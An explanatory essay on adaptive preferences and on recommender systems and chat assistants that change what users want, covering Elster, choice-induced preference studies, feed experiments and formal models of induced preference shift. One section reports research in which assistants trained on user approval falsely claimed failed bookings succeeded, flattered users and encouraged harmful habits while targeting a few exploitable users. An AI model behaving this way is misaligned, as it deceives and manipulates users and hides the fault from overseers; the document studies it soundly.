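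For example, Nadia ran marathons until she injured her knee. In one version of her story, she gradually comes to see marathons as vain and silly, without noticing that her opinion has changed. In another, she misses running, decides that brooding about it is spoiling her year, and joins a swimming club, hoping to learn to love swimming. In both versions, she no longer wants to run six months later. Elster thought that unconscious adjustment typically lowers people's opinion of the option they have lost, while character planning tends to raise their opinion of the ones that remain.

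He also suggested that adaptation is reversible in a way that learning is not. If a surgeon repairs Nadia's knee and her contempt for marathons disappears, it probably depended on the injury. If she had learned something about marathons, she should still believe it after the operation. This test is useful when someone can restore the lost option, but it can't show whether the change was bad. The swimmer might also go back to running, and that wouldn't make her months of enjoying the pool any worse.

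As with Bill's and Brenda's requests for a priest, a controller could tell Nadia's two stories apart only with information about how the change came about, which she may not have herself.

### Sen, Nussbaum and a list that does not move

The economist Amartya Sen thought the problem was most serious for people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time. They may learn to hope for little and take pleasure in small comforts, so a measure of satisfaction would understate what they lack. He often cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Sen doubted that the widows were healthier, and thought they had come to regard poor health as normal.

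The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh that had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until they heard through a government programme that it was bad and could be improved.

Neither case settles what the women wanted, because it is easier to show that people expect little than that they don't want more. A widow may want to be well but see no point in telling a surveyor that she isn't, and a villager may stay silent about the water because nobody has ever acted on a complaint.

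Sen and Nussbaum both proposed judging a society by people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. Nussbaum listed ten that every society should guarantee at some minimum level, including bodily health and control over one's environment. The list serves as a set point that doesn't drop when people lower their hopes. People remain free to turn an option down, so someone with enough food may still fast. But individuals don't set their own targets, and anyone who disagrees with an item has to win a public argument about it.

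Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences need no correction. He thinks preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are often fully rational and worth pursuing, and that we can tell which ones are from the person's own appraisal of them. If Nadia thinks about her love of swimming, remembers that it began with an injury and is glad to have it, the injury alone is no reason to discount it.

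This is surely right about most of the adjustments in an ordinary life. People who cannot become concert pianists or live in two cities at once usually come to want something else, and it would be unreasonable to keep counting the lives they no longer want as losses. But a person's appraisal can adapt too. A woman who has learned to expect little may also have learned to approve of women who expect little, and she would then endorse her own preference on reflection. Some philosophers ask instead whether the preference depends on her not knowing where it came from. By this test, the contempt of the Nadia who despises marathons is suspect if learning its origin would be enough to end it, but contempt can also persist out of habit after a person learns its origin.

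### What happens after a choice

Elster explained the fox's change with the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger developed in the 1950s. Dissonance is the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict with each other or with one's actions, and Festinger held that people change their attitudes to relieve it. His student Jack Brehm tested this by asking 225 women at the University of Minnesota to rate eight household objects, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8 (*Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, 1956).

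As payment, each woman could choose between two of the objects. Brehm picked the pair using her ratings but pretended it was random. He packed the chosen object with her belongings, then asked her to rate all eight again. Among women whose initial ratings of the two objects were within about a point and a half of each other, and who received no further information about them, the chosen object's rating rose by 0.26 points on average and the rejected object's fell by 0.66.

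The drop in her rating of the rejected object resembles sour grapes because she could no longer have it, though unlike the fox, she had given it up by choice. Brehm gave an object to another 30 women without offering them a choice, and their ratings of it did not change on average. So owning something was not enough to make it more attractive, which counts slightly against the idea that people automatically come to want whatever they are given.

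Psychologists repeated versions of this experiment for fifty years before Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out a flaw. Ratings measure preferences imperfectly, and a later choice gives information about those preferences that the first rating did not capture.

To see how this can produce an apparent change, suppose every woman at first rates the toaster 0.5 points above the lamp, but half of them actually prefer the toaster by 2 points and the other half prefer the lamp by 1 point. The first ratings are right on average but wrong for each woman. Each woman takes the object she really prefers, and the second ratings happen to be accurate. Among those who took the toaster, its lead grows from 0.5 points to 2. Among those who took the lamp, it goes from 0.5 points behind to 1 point ahead. In both groups the chosen object has gained 1.5 points on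 the other, although nobody's preference has changed.

Brehm excluded 48 women who chose the object they had rated lower, but this does not solve the problem. In the example, excluding such women would leave only those who took the toaster, who still show a gain of 1.5. A comparison group that made no choice would include both kinds of women, so its average would stay at 0.5 and show no gain. Brehm checked the excluded women and found that, if anything, their ratings had also moved in favour of what they chose. This reassured him, but stable preferences would produce the same pattern.

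A similar mistake affected an experiment in which Egan, Santos and Bloom gave four-year-olds stickers that they appeared to like equally. Each child chose between stickers A and B, then between the one she had rejected and a third, C. The children took the rejected sticker 37 per cent of the time, and the researchers compared this with 50 per cent. But if a child prefers A to B, only three rankings are possible: ABC, ACB and CAB. B ranks above C in only one of them, so a child whose preferences never changed would choose B about a third of the time.

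Chen and Risen tested their argument by asking 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice. Half the students chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth before ranking them all again, and the other half chose after both rankings. The chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one in the first group. It gained 1.75 places in the second group, even though those students had not yet made the choice or learned that they would be asked to. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

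The students knew they would receive only one of the many prints they chose, which may have given them little to rationalise. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would get the print they picked. The gains were 1.94 places for those who chose between the rankings and 0.94 for those who chose afterwards. If choosing had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time, so the result was suggestive but just missed the usual 5 per cent threshold.

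In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that the theorem behind the criticism is incorrect as Chen and Risen stated it, though part of it can be saved. But the experiments do not depend on the theorem, because a change that appears before a choice can't be an effect of that choice.

### The corrected experiments

Researchers then looked for experiments that would separate the two explanations. *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* describes one in which people rated holiday destinations, made a blind choice that their existing preferences could not guide, and rated the destinations again. Their ratings still changed. *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* reports that hypothetical choices between destinations still affected people's preferences two and a half to three years later.

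*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that had corrected for the flaw, with 2,191 participants in total. It found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign that selective publication of positive results had distorted this estimate.

In Chen and Risen's second experiment, the two groups differed by one place in a ranking of 15 prints. That is about 0.38 standard deviations, almost exactly the average in the later studies. So choosing a print moved it about one place relative to the rejected one. A larger sample would probably have given a clearer result.

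The effect is therefore real but modest, and most of these experiments concern things that people do not feel strongly about. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on how AI systems influence preferences, concludes from the literature that choices change preferences mostly when those preferences are already weak or uncertain. A person's preference for a print they ranked seventh is likely to fit that description, unlike their desire for clean water. The experiments show that choosing can change what people want, which makes Elster's mechanism more believable. They give much less support to the claim that years of deprivation can remove a strong desire, because none of the participants were deprived of anything important.

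Preferences that adjust to what is available cause trouble for a controller that learns from choices. If it offers someone a toaster or a lamp and she takes the toaster, her choice is evidence that she wanted it, but choosing it also makes her want it slightly more. The controller could therefore overestimate how much she liked toasters before she chose. One choice would hardly matter, but the effect could matter in an online system that offers thousands of choices a year.

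### How much people change in ten years

People may also change over decades without noticing how much. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, mostly recruited through a television show's website. Of these, 7,130 named their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday. Some said which of these had been different ten years earlier, and others predicted which would be different ten years later. The researchers compared the predictions of 30-year-olds, for example, with what 40-year-olds remembered, since both concerned the same decade of life. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted. A separate sample of 2,717 people gave a similar result for values such as security and success.

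Quoidbach and colleagues thought the mistake could cost people money. They asked one group how much they would pay today to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, and another group how much they would pay to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform in the coming week. The first group would pay $129 on average, and the second $80.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that this comparison was unfair. Someone whose favourite band has since made three dull albums has a good reason to pay less, but nobody can know whether a current favourite will do the same. He also objected that the researchers had not followed the same people over time, so the older group's memories might be wrong. The researchers had checked those memories against a separate survey that measured the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On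 a scale where 1 means no change, the survey result was 0.52, compared with 0.51 from their own participants' memories and 0.65 from their predictions. This is good evidence that the memories were roughly accurate, but it covers only personality, measured with a different questionnaire, and not tastes or values.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a more serious problem. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains it with the example of someone who scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and expects to move 15 points in ten years, but has no idea in which direction. Her best prediction is 50, halfway between 35 and 65, so she seems to predict no change even though she expects to move 15 points.

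The questions about favourites have a similar weakness. Suppose someone thinks that each of his five favourites has a 40 per cent chance of changing. He expects two changes, but he will answer "the same" to all five questions because that is the more likely answer each time. If two favourites do change, he will appear to have expected no change, even though he expected the right number of changes.

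Quoidbach and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, as a person, and the gap between reported and predicted change remained. Ellenberg's readers reanalysed some of the other data and found that most of the illusion disappeared. The gap may also depend on culture, since The Psychologist reports that Haas and Omura found differences between Japanese and American adults. People probably underestimate somewhat how much they will change, but the study likely exaggerates the effect.

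### Following the same people

In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) surveyed the same 155 American college students twice, a year apart, and the same 203 graduating students twice, four months apart. Each time, the students answered questions about their personalities and rated how important ten values were to them, including tradition, achievement and pleasure. In the first survey they also predicted their later answers, and in the second they tried to recall their earlier ones.

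On average across all the measures, the students changed 0.72 standard deviations more than they had predicted and 0.51 more than they remembered. On most measures the group's average barely moved, because about as many students' scores rose as fell. A controller that served the average student would have had little to correct, even though many students' answers had changed.

Some of that movement is probably measurement error. Suppose Priya's regard for tradition stays at 6 on the study's nine-point scale, but on any given day she is equally likely to answer 5, 6 or 7. Two of her answers will differ by 0.9 points on average. If she predicts that next year's answer will be the same as today's, she will seem to have underestimated her change by 0.9 points on average, although she has not changed. The results fit this explanation, because students underestimated the size of their change on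 every measure except a ten-question personality test, which gave more consistent results over two weeks than the shorter test.

Even trivial preferences can be highly consistent over a short period. When Chen and Risen's students ranked the same 15 prints twice in one session, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.86. Over longer periods, some preferences change more than others. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, which vary with hunger and tiredness, from goals, commitments and values, and consider abstract values relatively persistent. They also cite surveys in which values differ between generations, partly according to how secure people were when young. In the study by Quoidbach and colleagues, older people reported less change in both tastes and values over the previous decade than younger people did.

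A controller therefore needs to update different targets at different speeds. If it asked Priya about tradition every week and reset its target to match each answer, it would change the target after two out of three answers, on average, even though the value itself had stayed at 6. Averaging a year of her answers would remove most of that noise, but the controller couldn't use a year-long average to decide whether she wants lunch.

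## Recommender systems and chat assistants that change what users want

A video site shows Ines ten clips a day and records which ones she clicks on. Its recommender system, the software that picks the clips, uses that record to decide what to show her next. She currently clicks on six in ten cooking clips and three in ten true crime clips. Suppose she comes to like true crime more as she sees more of it, so that after each day of true crime clips she clicks on one more in ten of them, up to nine in ten.

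A recommender that maximises today's clicks shows Ines cooking every day and gets 6 clicks a day. One that maximises clicks over 20 days would get 120 from cooking and 159 from true crime, so it shows her true crime. The first six days bring in 33 clicks instead of 36, but the remaining 14 bring in 9 each. By the second week she prefers true crime. Nobody at the company needs to have intended this, because the system gets more clicks when Ines is easier to please, and what it shows her affects how easy she is to please.

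The calculation is similar to the one for Maya, who could come to enjoy string quartets after 30 dull hours. But Maya's total measured what she got out of her evenings, whereas Ines's counts clicks, which can rise without her evenings improving.

### A simulation of drifting tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration of this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They used simulated users because nobody can check an estimate against a real person's true preferences.

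The simulation represents each user's taste and each item of content as a direction on a circle. An item is most engaging when its direction matches the user's taste, and worth nothing when the two are at right angles. At each step, the recommender shows a list and the user picks an item, usually in line with her taste. Her taste then shifts slightly towards one she expects future lists to satisfy. This rule comes from an economic model of chosen preferences.

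The users all started near 130 degrees. Carroll and colleagues also made them choose more consistently in some parts of the circle than in others. The chance of picking an item is proportional to

$$e^{\beta m}$$

where $m$ is how well the item matches the user's taste and $\beta$ is how consistently she chooses. Suppose a list has one perfect match ($m = 1$) and one unrelated item ($m = 0$). With $\beta = 1$, its value near 80 degrees, she picks the match 73 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 4$, its value near 270 degrees, she picks it 98 per cent of the time. Predictable users are easier to satisfy, so a recommender can gain by moving people towards the places where they are predictable.

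To estimate such shifts before releasing a new recommender, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 records of users choosing from earlier recommenders' lists. The model estimates a user's next preferences from her past choices, and is trained so that these estimates predict what she actually picked. To simulate her future with the new recommender, the model predicts her choice from a list the recommender would show her, adds that choice to her history, and repeats. Its estimates were nearly as good as those of a method that was given the true rules of preference change. The model requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, but a moderately wrong assumption made the estimates only slightly worse.

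They then compared recommenders that maximised immediate engagement with recommenders trained over a longer horizon. The table gives the average total engagement per user, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Immediate engagement | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Her initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
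| Those she would have had with random lists | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training was 31 per cent better when judged by the users' preferences at the time, but the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The recommender that maximised immediate engagement pushed users in the same direction, though less far, so a short horizon reduces the problem without removing it. The heating controller also did not plan ahead, yet it let its occupant drift towards a colder room.

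The penalty adds the second and third rows to the training objective, with the same weight as the first. It kept users much closer to where they had started, but engagement fell by 30 per cent, to less than the short-horizon recommender achieved. Carroll and colleagues describe engagement as slightly lower, though a company that sells advertising would probably consider the drop significant.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on the incentive, so their simulation shows that the incentive can produce large shifts, but not how often it does. Random lists are also a rough stand-in for how someone's tastes would develop on their own. If a good recommendation introduced Gina to Brahms and she came to love his music, the method would penalise that recommendation, because random lists would probably not have had the same effect. Carroll and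 colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes. Giving equal weight to Gina's initial, current and hypothetical preferences is as much a choice as Elena's weighting of her present and future selves.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Experiments on real feeds measure several kinds of change that are easy to confuse, though any of them can happen without the others. Suppose a site moves angry political posts to the bottom of Ines's feed. Her exposure changes at once, because she sees fewer of them. Her mood may improve while she scrolls. Her attitude to the other party's supporters may soften over some weeks. Her preferences have changed only if she would now rank her options differently, such as which accounts to read or which policies to support.

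During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta worked with academics on experiments that greatly changed what users saw. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports one involving 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, Facebook showed some of them fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts made up 36 per cent of what these users saw, compared with 54 per cent in the control group. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims.

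The users with altered feeds were also more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw. Their taste for such posts may have been as strong as before, or the remaining posts may have been more interesting than average.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Guess and colleagues, reports an experiment that showed people posts in chronological order instead of ranking them by algorithm. People spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues note that neither this experiment nor two others, one that reduced reshared posts and one that removed political adverts, found an effect on political attitudes.

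These null results are good evidence against large effects over a few months. Cunningham (2023) objected that most of the discussion was about whether the changes had any effect at all. He argued that "no effect", read sympathetically, meant no effect larger than 0.03 standard deviations. But Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. If people's answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, those two figures are 0.75 and 3 points.

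A small average change can also result from large changes in a few people. If 3 users in 100 moved by one standard deviation and the rest did not move, the average change would be 0.03 standard deviations.

### Experiments that reorder live feeds

Researchers have since found a way to alter feeds without a company's help. Volunteers install a browser extension that reorders posts before they appear on the screen.

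In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how often 1,256 American users of X saw certain political posts in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged any post with at least four. After three days with an unaltered feed, one group saw 91 per cent fewer flagged posts than its control group for a week, and another saw 23 per cent more. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. The first group ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than its controls, and the second 2.5 degrees cooler. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

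Changes in mood, by contrast, were detected only during the experiment. In short surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer flagged posts rated their anger about 5 points lower out of 100 and their sadness about 4 points lower, while those who saw more reported increases of similar size. In the survey after the experiment, neither group's emotions differed significantly from its controls'. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the emotional effects were probably short-lived. That is likely, but the later survey may have been too coarse to pick up a small difference, because it asked how often people had felt each emotion over the past week, on a five-point scale.

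About three quarters of the participants said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X, so most could neither approve of the change in their feelings nor object to it.

Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test. They assigned 9,386 people to one of five new ranking methods or a control group, and altered their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds for six months around the 2024 election. One method moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insults down, and another added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum. With all five methods pooled, hostility between parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own.

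An effect this small could easily have gone undetected in the Facebook experiment, so the two results do not contradict each other. The effect also appeared in only one of the ten outcomes that Stray and colleagues had planned to test, and ten tests at the 5 per cent level would produce an average of 0.5 false positives if there were no real effects. The similar result on X makes chance a less likely explanation. The ranking's true effect might also be larger, because the extension could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

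They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that saw added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. A controller with their satisfaction as its only target would have treated this decline as an error and reversed it, and the improvement in their attitudes would have been reversed too.

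### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The researchers designed the new ranking in both of those experiments, whereas *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranking. For about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. About three quarters of these users had already been using the algorithmic feed.

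Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved an index of views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For instance, 25 per cent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed party allegiance, hostility between parties or well-being.

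Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the accounts people follow. By the end, 11.7 per cent of the users who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Conservative accounts also supplied 60 per cent more of the posts in the switchers' chronological feeds. A list of followed accounts works rather like a thermostat's setting, because it determines what the chronological feed delivers. The algorithm showed people new accounts, some people followed them, and the chronological feed would keep showing posts from those accounts after the algorithm was gone.

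This is the best evidence here that a deployed system can change people's choices in a way that lasts after it is turned off. But Gauthier and colleagues compared people who had chosen the chronological feed with people who had not, rather than turning the algorithm on and then off for the same people. They acknowledge that the two groups may differ in unmeasured ways, such as how much they want to control what they see.

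Following a new account is also weak evidence that a user has a new end. Like the shopper who changed her toothpaste after reading a magazine article, a man who has always cared about crime may follow an activist because he has just learned that she writes about it. Party allegiance is probably closer to the lasting commitments that Kanwal and Tran distinguish from passing wants, and seven weeks of exposure to the algorithm did not change it.

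### Assistants trained on approval

A recommender can only choose among things other people have made, while a chat assistant writes its own replies and can fit them to one person's doubts and hopes. If its training rewards replies that users like, it can score higher by helping users, flattering them or misleading them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training produces, using other language models to simulate the users and their ratings. In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking failed without the user seeing it. Admitting the failure tended to earn a poor rating. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to discourage the user from taking the trip. In other settings, it learned to agree with extreme political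 views and to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement.

The assistant could also learn to treat users differently. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, it identified them from clues in their background and behaved well with almost everyone else. This makes the problem hard to find, because a random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of including none with such a user.

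Adding ordinary safety training, or using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data, helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

An obvious objection is that the users were not real. Williams and colleagues concede that one of their settings, in which users felt better after taking harmful advice, is unrealistic. They reply that the problem could arise even if only a small minority of real users gave ratings this exploitable, and the 2 per cent result supports this. Some people probably do reward flattery, but the experiment cannot show how many.

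It also provides limited evidence about changing preferences. The traveller with the imaginary ticket still wants the same trip but has a false belief about it. The user who is told that his bad habit is fine already wanted to hear that. The assistant had learned to tamper with the measurement, like someone holding a match under a thermostat's sensor. Each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges, so the experiment could not show whether months of such replies would change what a person wanted.

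### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI reported a related failure in ChatGPT, its widely used assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

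The checks before release mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. User trials like this one measure ratings and usage, so they were likely to favour the same agreeableness that training had rewarded, and could easily miss the problem.

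OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions that Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the earlier version the next day. This met Wiener's condition that people should be able to interfere with a machine while there is still time. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

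The episode shows that approval can be a poor target in real use as well as in simulations. The effect of the ratings themselves is unclear, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The company also does not report whether users wanted different things after a few days of flattery.

### How one could tell that users had changed

There is therefore much stronger evidence for an incentive to change users than for lasting change in what users want. Kanwal and Tran write that a weekend of YouTube recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan. Many people could probably name an example, but the paper cites no measurement of this effect, and such a fan may only have discovered a taste she already had.

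The four feed experiments measured attitudes too early to distinguish a change that fades within a fortnight from one that lasts for years. Nyhan and colleagues, and Stray and colleagues, surveyed people while their feeds were still altered. Gauthier and colleagues paid people to keep their assigned setting until they had finished the last survey, and Piccardi and colleagues asked their final questions the day after the experiment ended.

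The surveys themselves may have influenced participants. Kanwal and Tran argue that asking people for their preferences partly creates those preferences, and Piccardi's participants answered about 13 questions on the opposing party in ten days. But the control groups in Piccardi's study answered the same questions, so the repetition alone cannot explain the difference between the groups.

Rising engagement also does not show whether users' preferences have changed. People who switched to X's algorithm used the site more than those who did not, but they might have become easier to please, or the algorithm might have found posts that suited their existing tastes. To separate these explanations for Ines, the site could set aside 20 true-crime clips of similar quality. It would show her ten at random before turning on the recommender and the other ten two months after she has gone back to an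 ordinary feed. If she clicked on three the first time and nine the second, better selection could not explain the increase, because the recommender would not have chosen either set. The site would also need to test a comparison group whose feeds it had not changed, since Ines might have started watching true crime because her sister did.

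## Formal models of AI systems serving changing preferences

A thermostat that can read a drifting set point follows it with only a small lag, but an AI system can seldom read a person's preferences directly. It observes which of two songs or two replies a person picks, and someone who slightly prefers jazz to folk will still often pick folk. Computer scientists call learning from such choices the "dueling bandits" problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

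### Learning a preference that drifts

Suppose Omar's music app offers him two kinds of music each time he opens it and records which one he plays. He picks jazz over folk 80 per cent of the time and jazz over rock 90 per cent of the time. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) measures the app's loss as the average chance that he would pick his favourite over each of the two options offered, minus one half. The loss is 0.85 − 0.5, or 0.35, for folk and rock, and 0.15 for jazz and folk. Offering jazz as both options gives no loss, but his choice then provides no information about whether he still prefers jazz.

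If Omar likes jazz best for the first 500 plays and folk best for the next 500, an app that always plays jazz does about as well as any single choice could, yet it is wrong half the time. *ANACONDA* (2022) uses a similar example to argue that comparing a learner with any fixed benchmark soon becomes meaningless when preferences change. The app's choices have to be compared with whatever Omar likes best at each step.

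Saha and Gupta measure the total drift, $V$, by taking the largest change in any of his pairwise probabilities at each step and adding these up over all $T$ steps. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of options, they prove that their algorithm keeps the average loss per step to about

$$\left(\frac{V}{T}\right)^{1/3}$$

and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. If the drift per step is one in a million, the loss is about 0.01. If it is one in a thousand, the loss is about 0.1, a fifth of the largest loss possible.

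The cube root comes from a compromise over how much of the past to use. If the app averages Omar's last $n$ choices, the error due to chance is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the oldest choices are out of date by $n$ times the drift per step. With a drift of one in a million, the two errors are equal at about 10,000 choices, where each is 0.01. With a drift of one in a thousand, they are equal at only about 100 choices, where each is 0.1. A thermostat can halve its lag by responding twice as fast, but an app that responds faster relies on fewer choices and starts to follow noise.

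The algorithm also needs $V$ in advance to set how fast it learns. Advance information matters for sudden changes in preferences too. Suppose Omar's preferences among ten options stay constant within each of ten long stretches but change suddenly between them. Over a million steps, the average loss is about 0.01 if the app is given the number of stretches in advance, and about 0.03 if it is not. Later work, including *ANACONDA* and *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (2023), studies methods that adapt without such information or that follow only the shifts that matter. The bounds may overstate the loss in ordinary cases. In Saha and Gupta's simulations of gradual drift, an older algorithm with no guarantee against a moving benchmark did nearly as well as theirs.

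These results suggest that independent change is manageable if it is slow. They offer no protection against induced change, because the benchmark is always Omar's current preferences, even if the app changed them.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The horizon is the number of steps over which rewards are summed.

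Carroll and colleagues add the person to this model. In their Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, $\theta$ stands for her "cognitive state", meaning everything about her that affects how she would evaluate a step. Each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function, and the transition function covers both the world and the person:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t,\, \theta_t,\, a_t)$$

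An action $a_t$ can therefore change the state of the world $s$, the person's reward function, or both.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. The theories turn him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and if the system does nothing he returns to his natural state. The two Bobs score the system's actions like this:

| Action | Natural Bob's score | Influenced Bob's score |
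|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step. Doing nothing for ten steps gives a total of 100. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step gives 800, because he scores the first step −100 and each of the other nine 100. Influencing him gives a higher total than doing nothing once the horizon reaches three steps, where the totals are 100 and 30. By natural Bob's scores, ten steps of conspiracy theories total −1,000.

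### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which version of Bob's preferences should count. The last column shows what the system would do under each one if Bob starts in his natural state and the horizon is ten steps.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | What happens to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Sees theories at every step |
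| Final reward | The person's at the end | Sees theories at every step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Left alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had if the system did nothing | Left alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the system may not alter how they evolve | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, looking one step ahead | Left alone |
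| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Left alone |

Final reward favours influencing people even more than real-time reward does, because it leaves out the earlier Bob's objections. Influencing Bob is rewarded even if there is only one step, since the changed Bob scores that step at 100. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. Raters judge a reply after reading it, so reading it can make them favour it.

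Optimising initial reward seems to remove the system's incentive to influence a person's preferences, but it can preserve preferences that should change. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and if he recovered, it would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Optimising initial reward can also cause a person to lose the preferences it was meant to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. The system encourages him because his initial preferences favour poetry, and it continues even when he scores every step at −10.

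Natural shifts reward was meant to leave room for people to develop, but it treats Derek the same way. Without the system, he would have kept his ambition and never become a poet, so the objective scores outcomes by that ambition. Final reward produces an odder plan, in which the system encourages him until just before the end and then stops, presumably so that he recovers his ambition in time to approve of the years he spent writing.

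Constrained real-time reward protects both men but, like the penalty in the recommender simulation, it also discourages changes that people welcome. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

A myopic system cannot plan to change Bob in order to earn more reward later, though it would keep feeding him theories if he already believed them. It can also do harm without planning to. Readers who are shown clickbait enjoy it slightly more than news, but they then lose trust in the site and enjoy everything on it less. A system that looks one step ahead shows the clickbait, while one that looks further ahead mostly avoids it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon also makes converting Bob worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove this for simple cases in which a person has two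 possible reward functions and cannot change back. In these cases, influence that eventually leads to a higher average reward always becomes optimal over a long enough horizon.

The remaining option, privileged reward, works well if somebody picks the right preferences. Some proposals would use the preferences a person would have if she knew more and thought more clearly, but nobody can observe those preferences.

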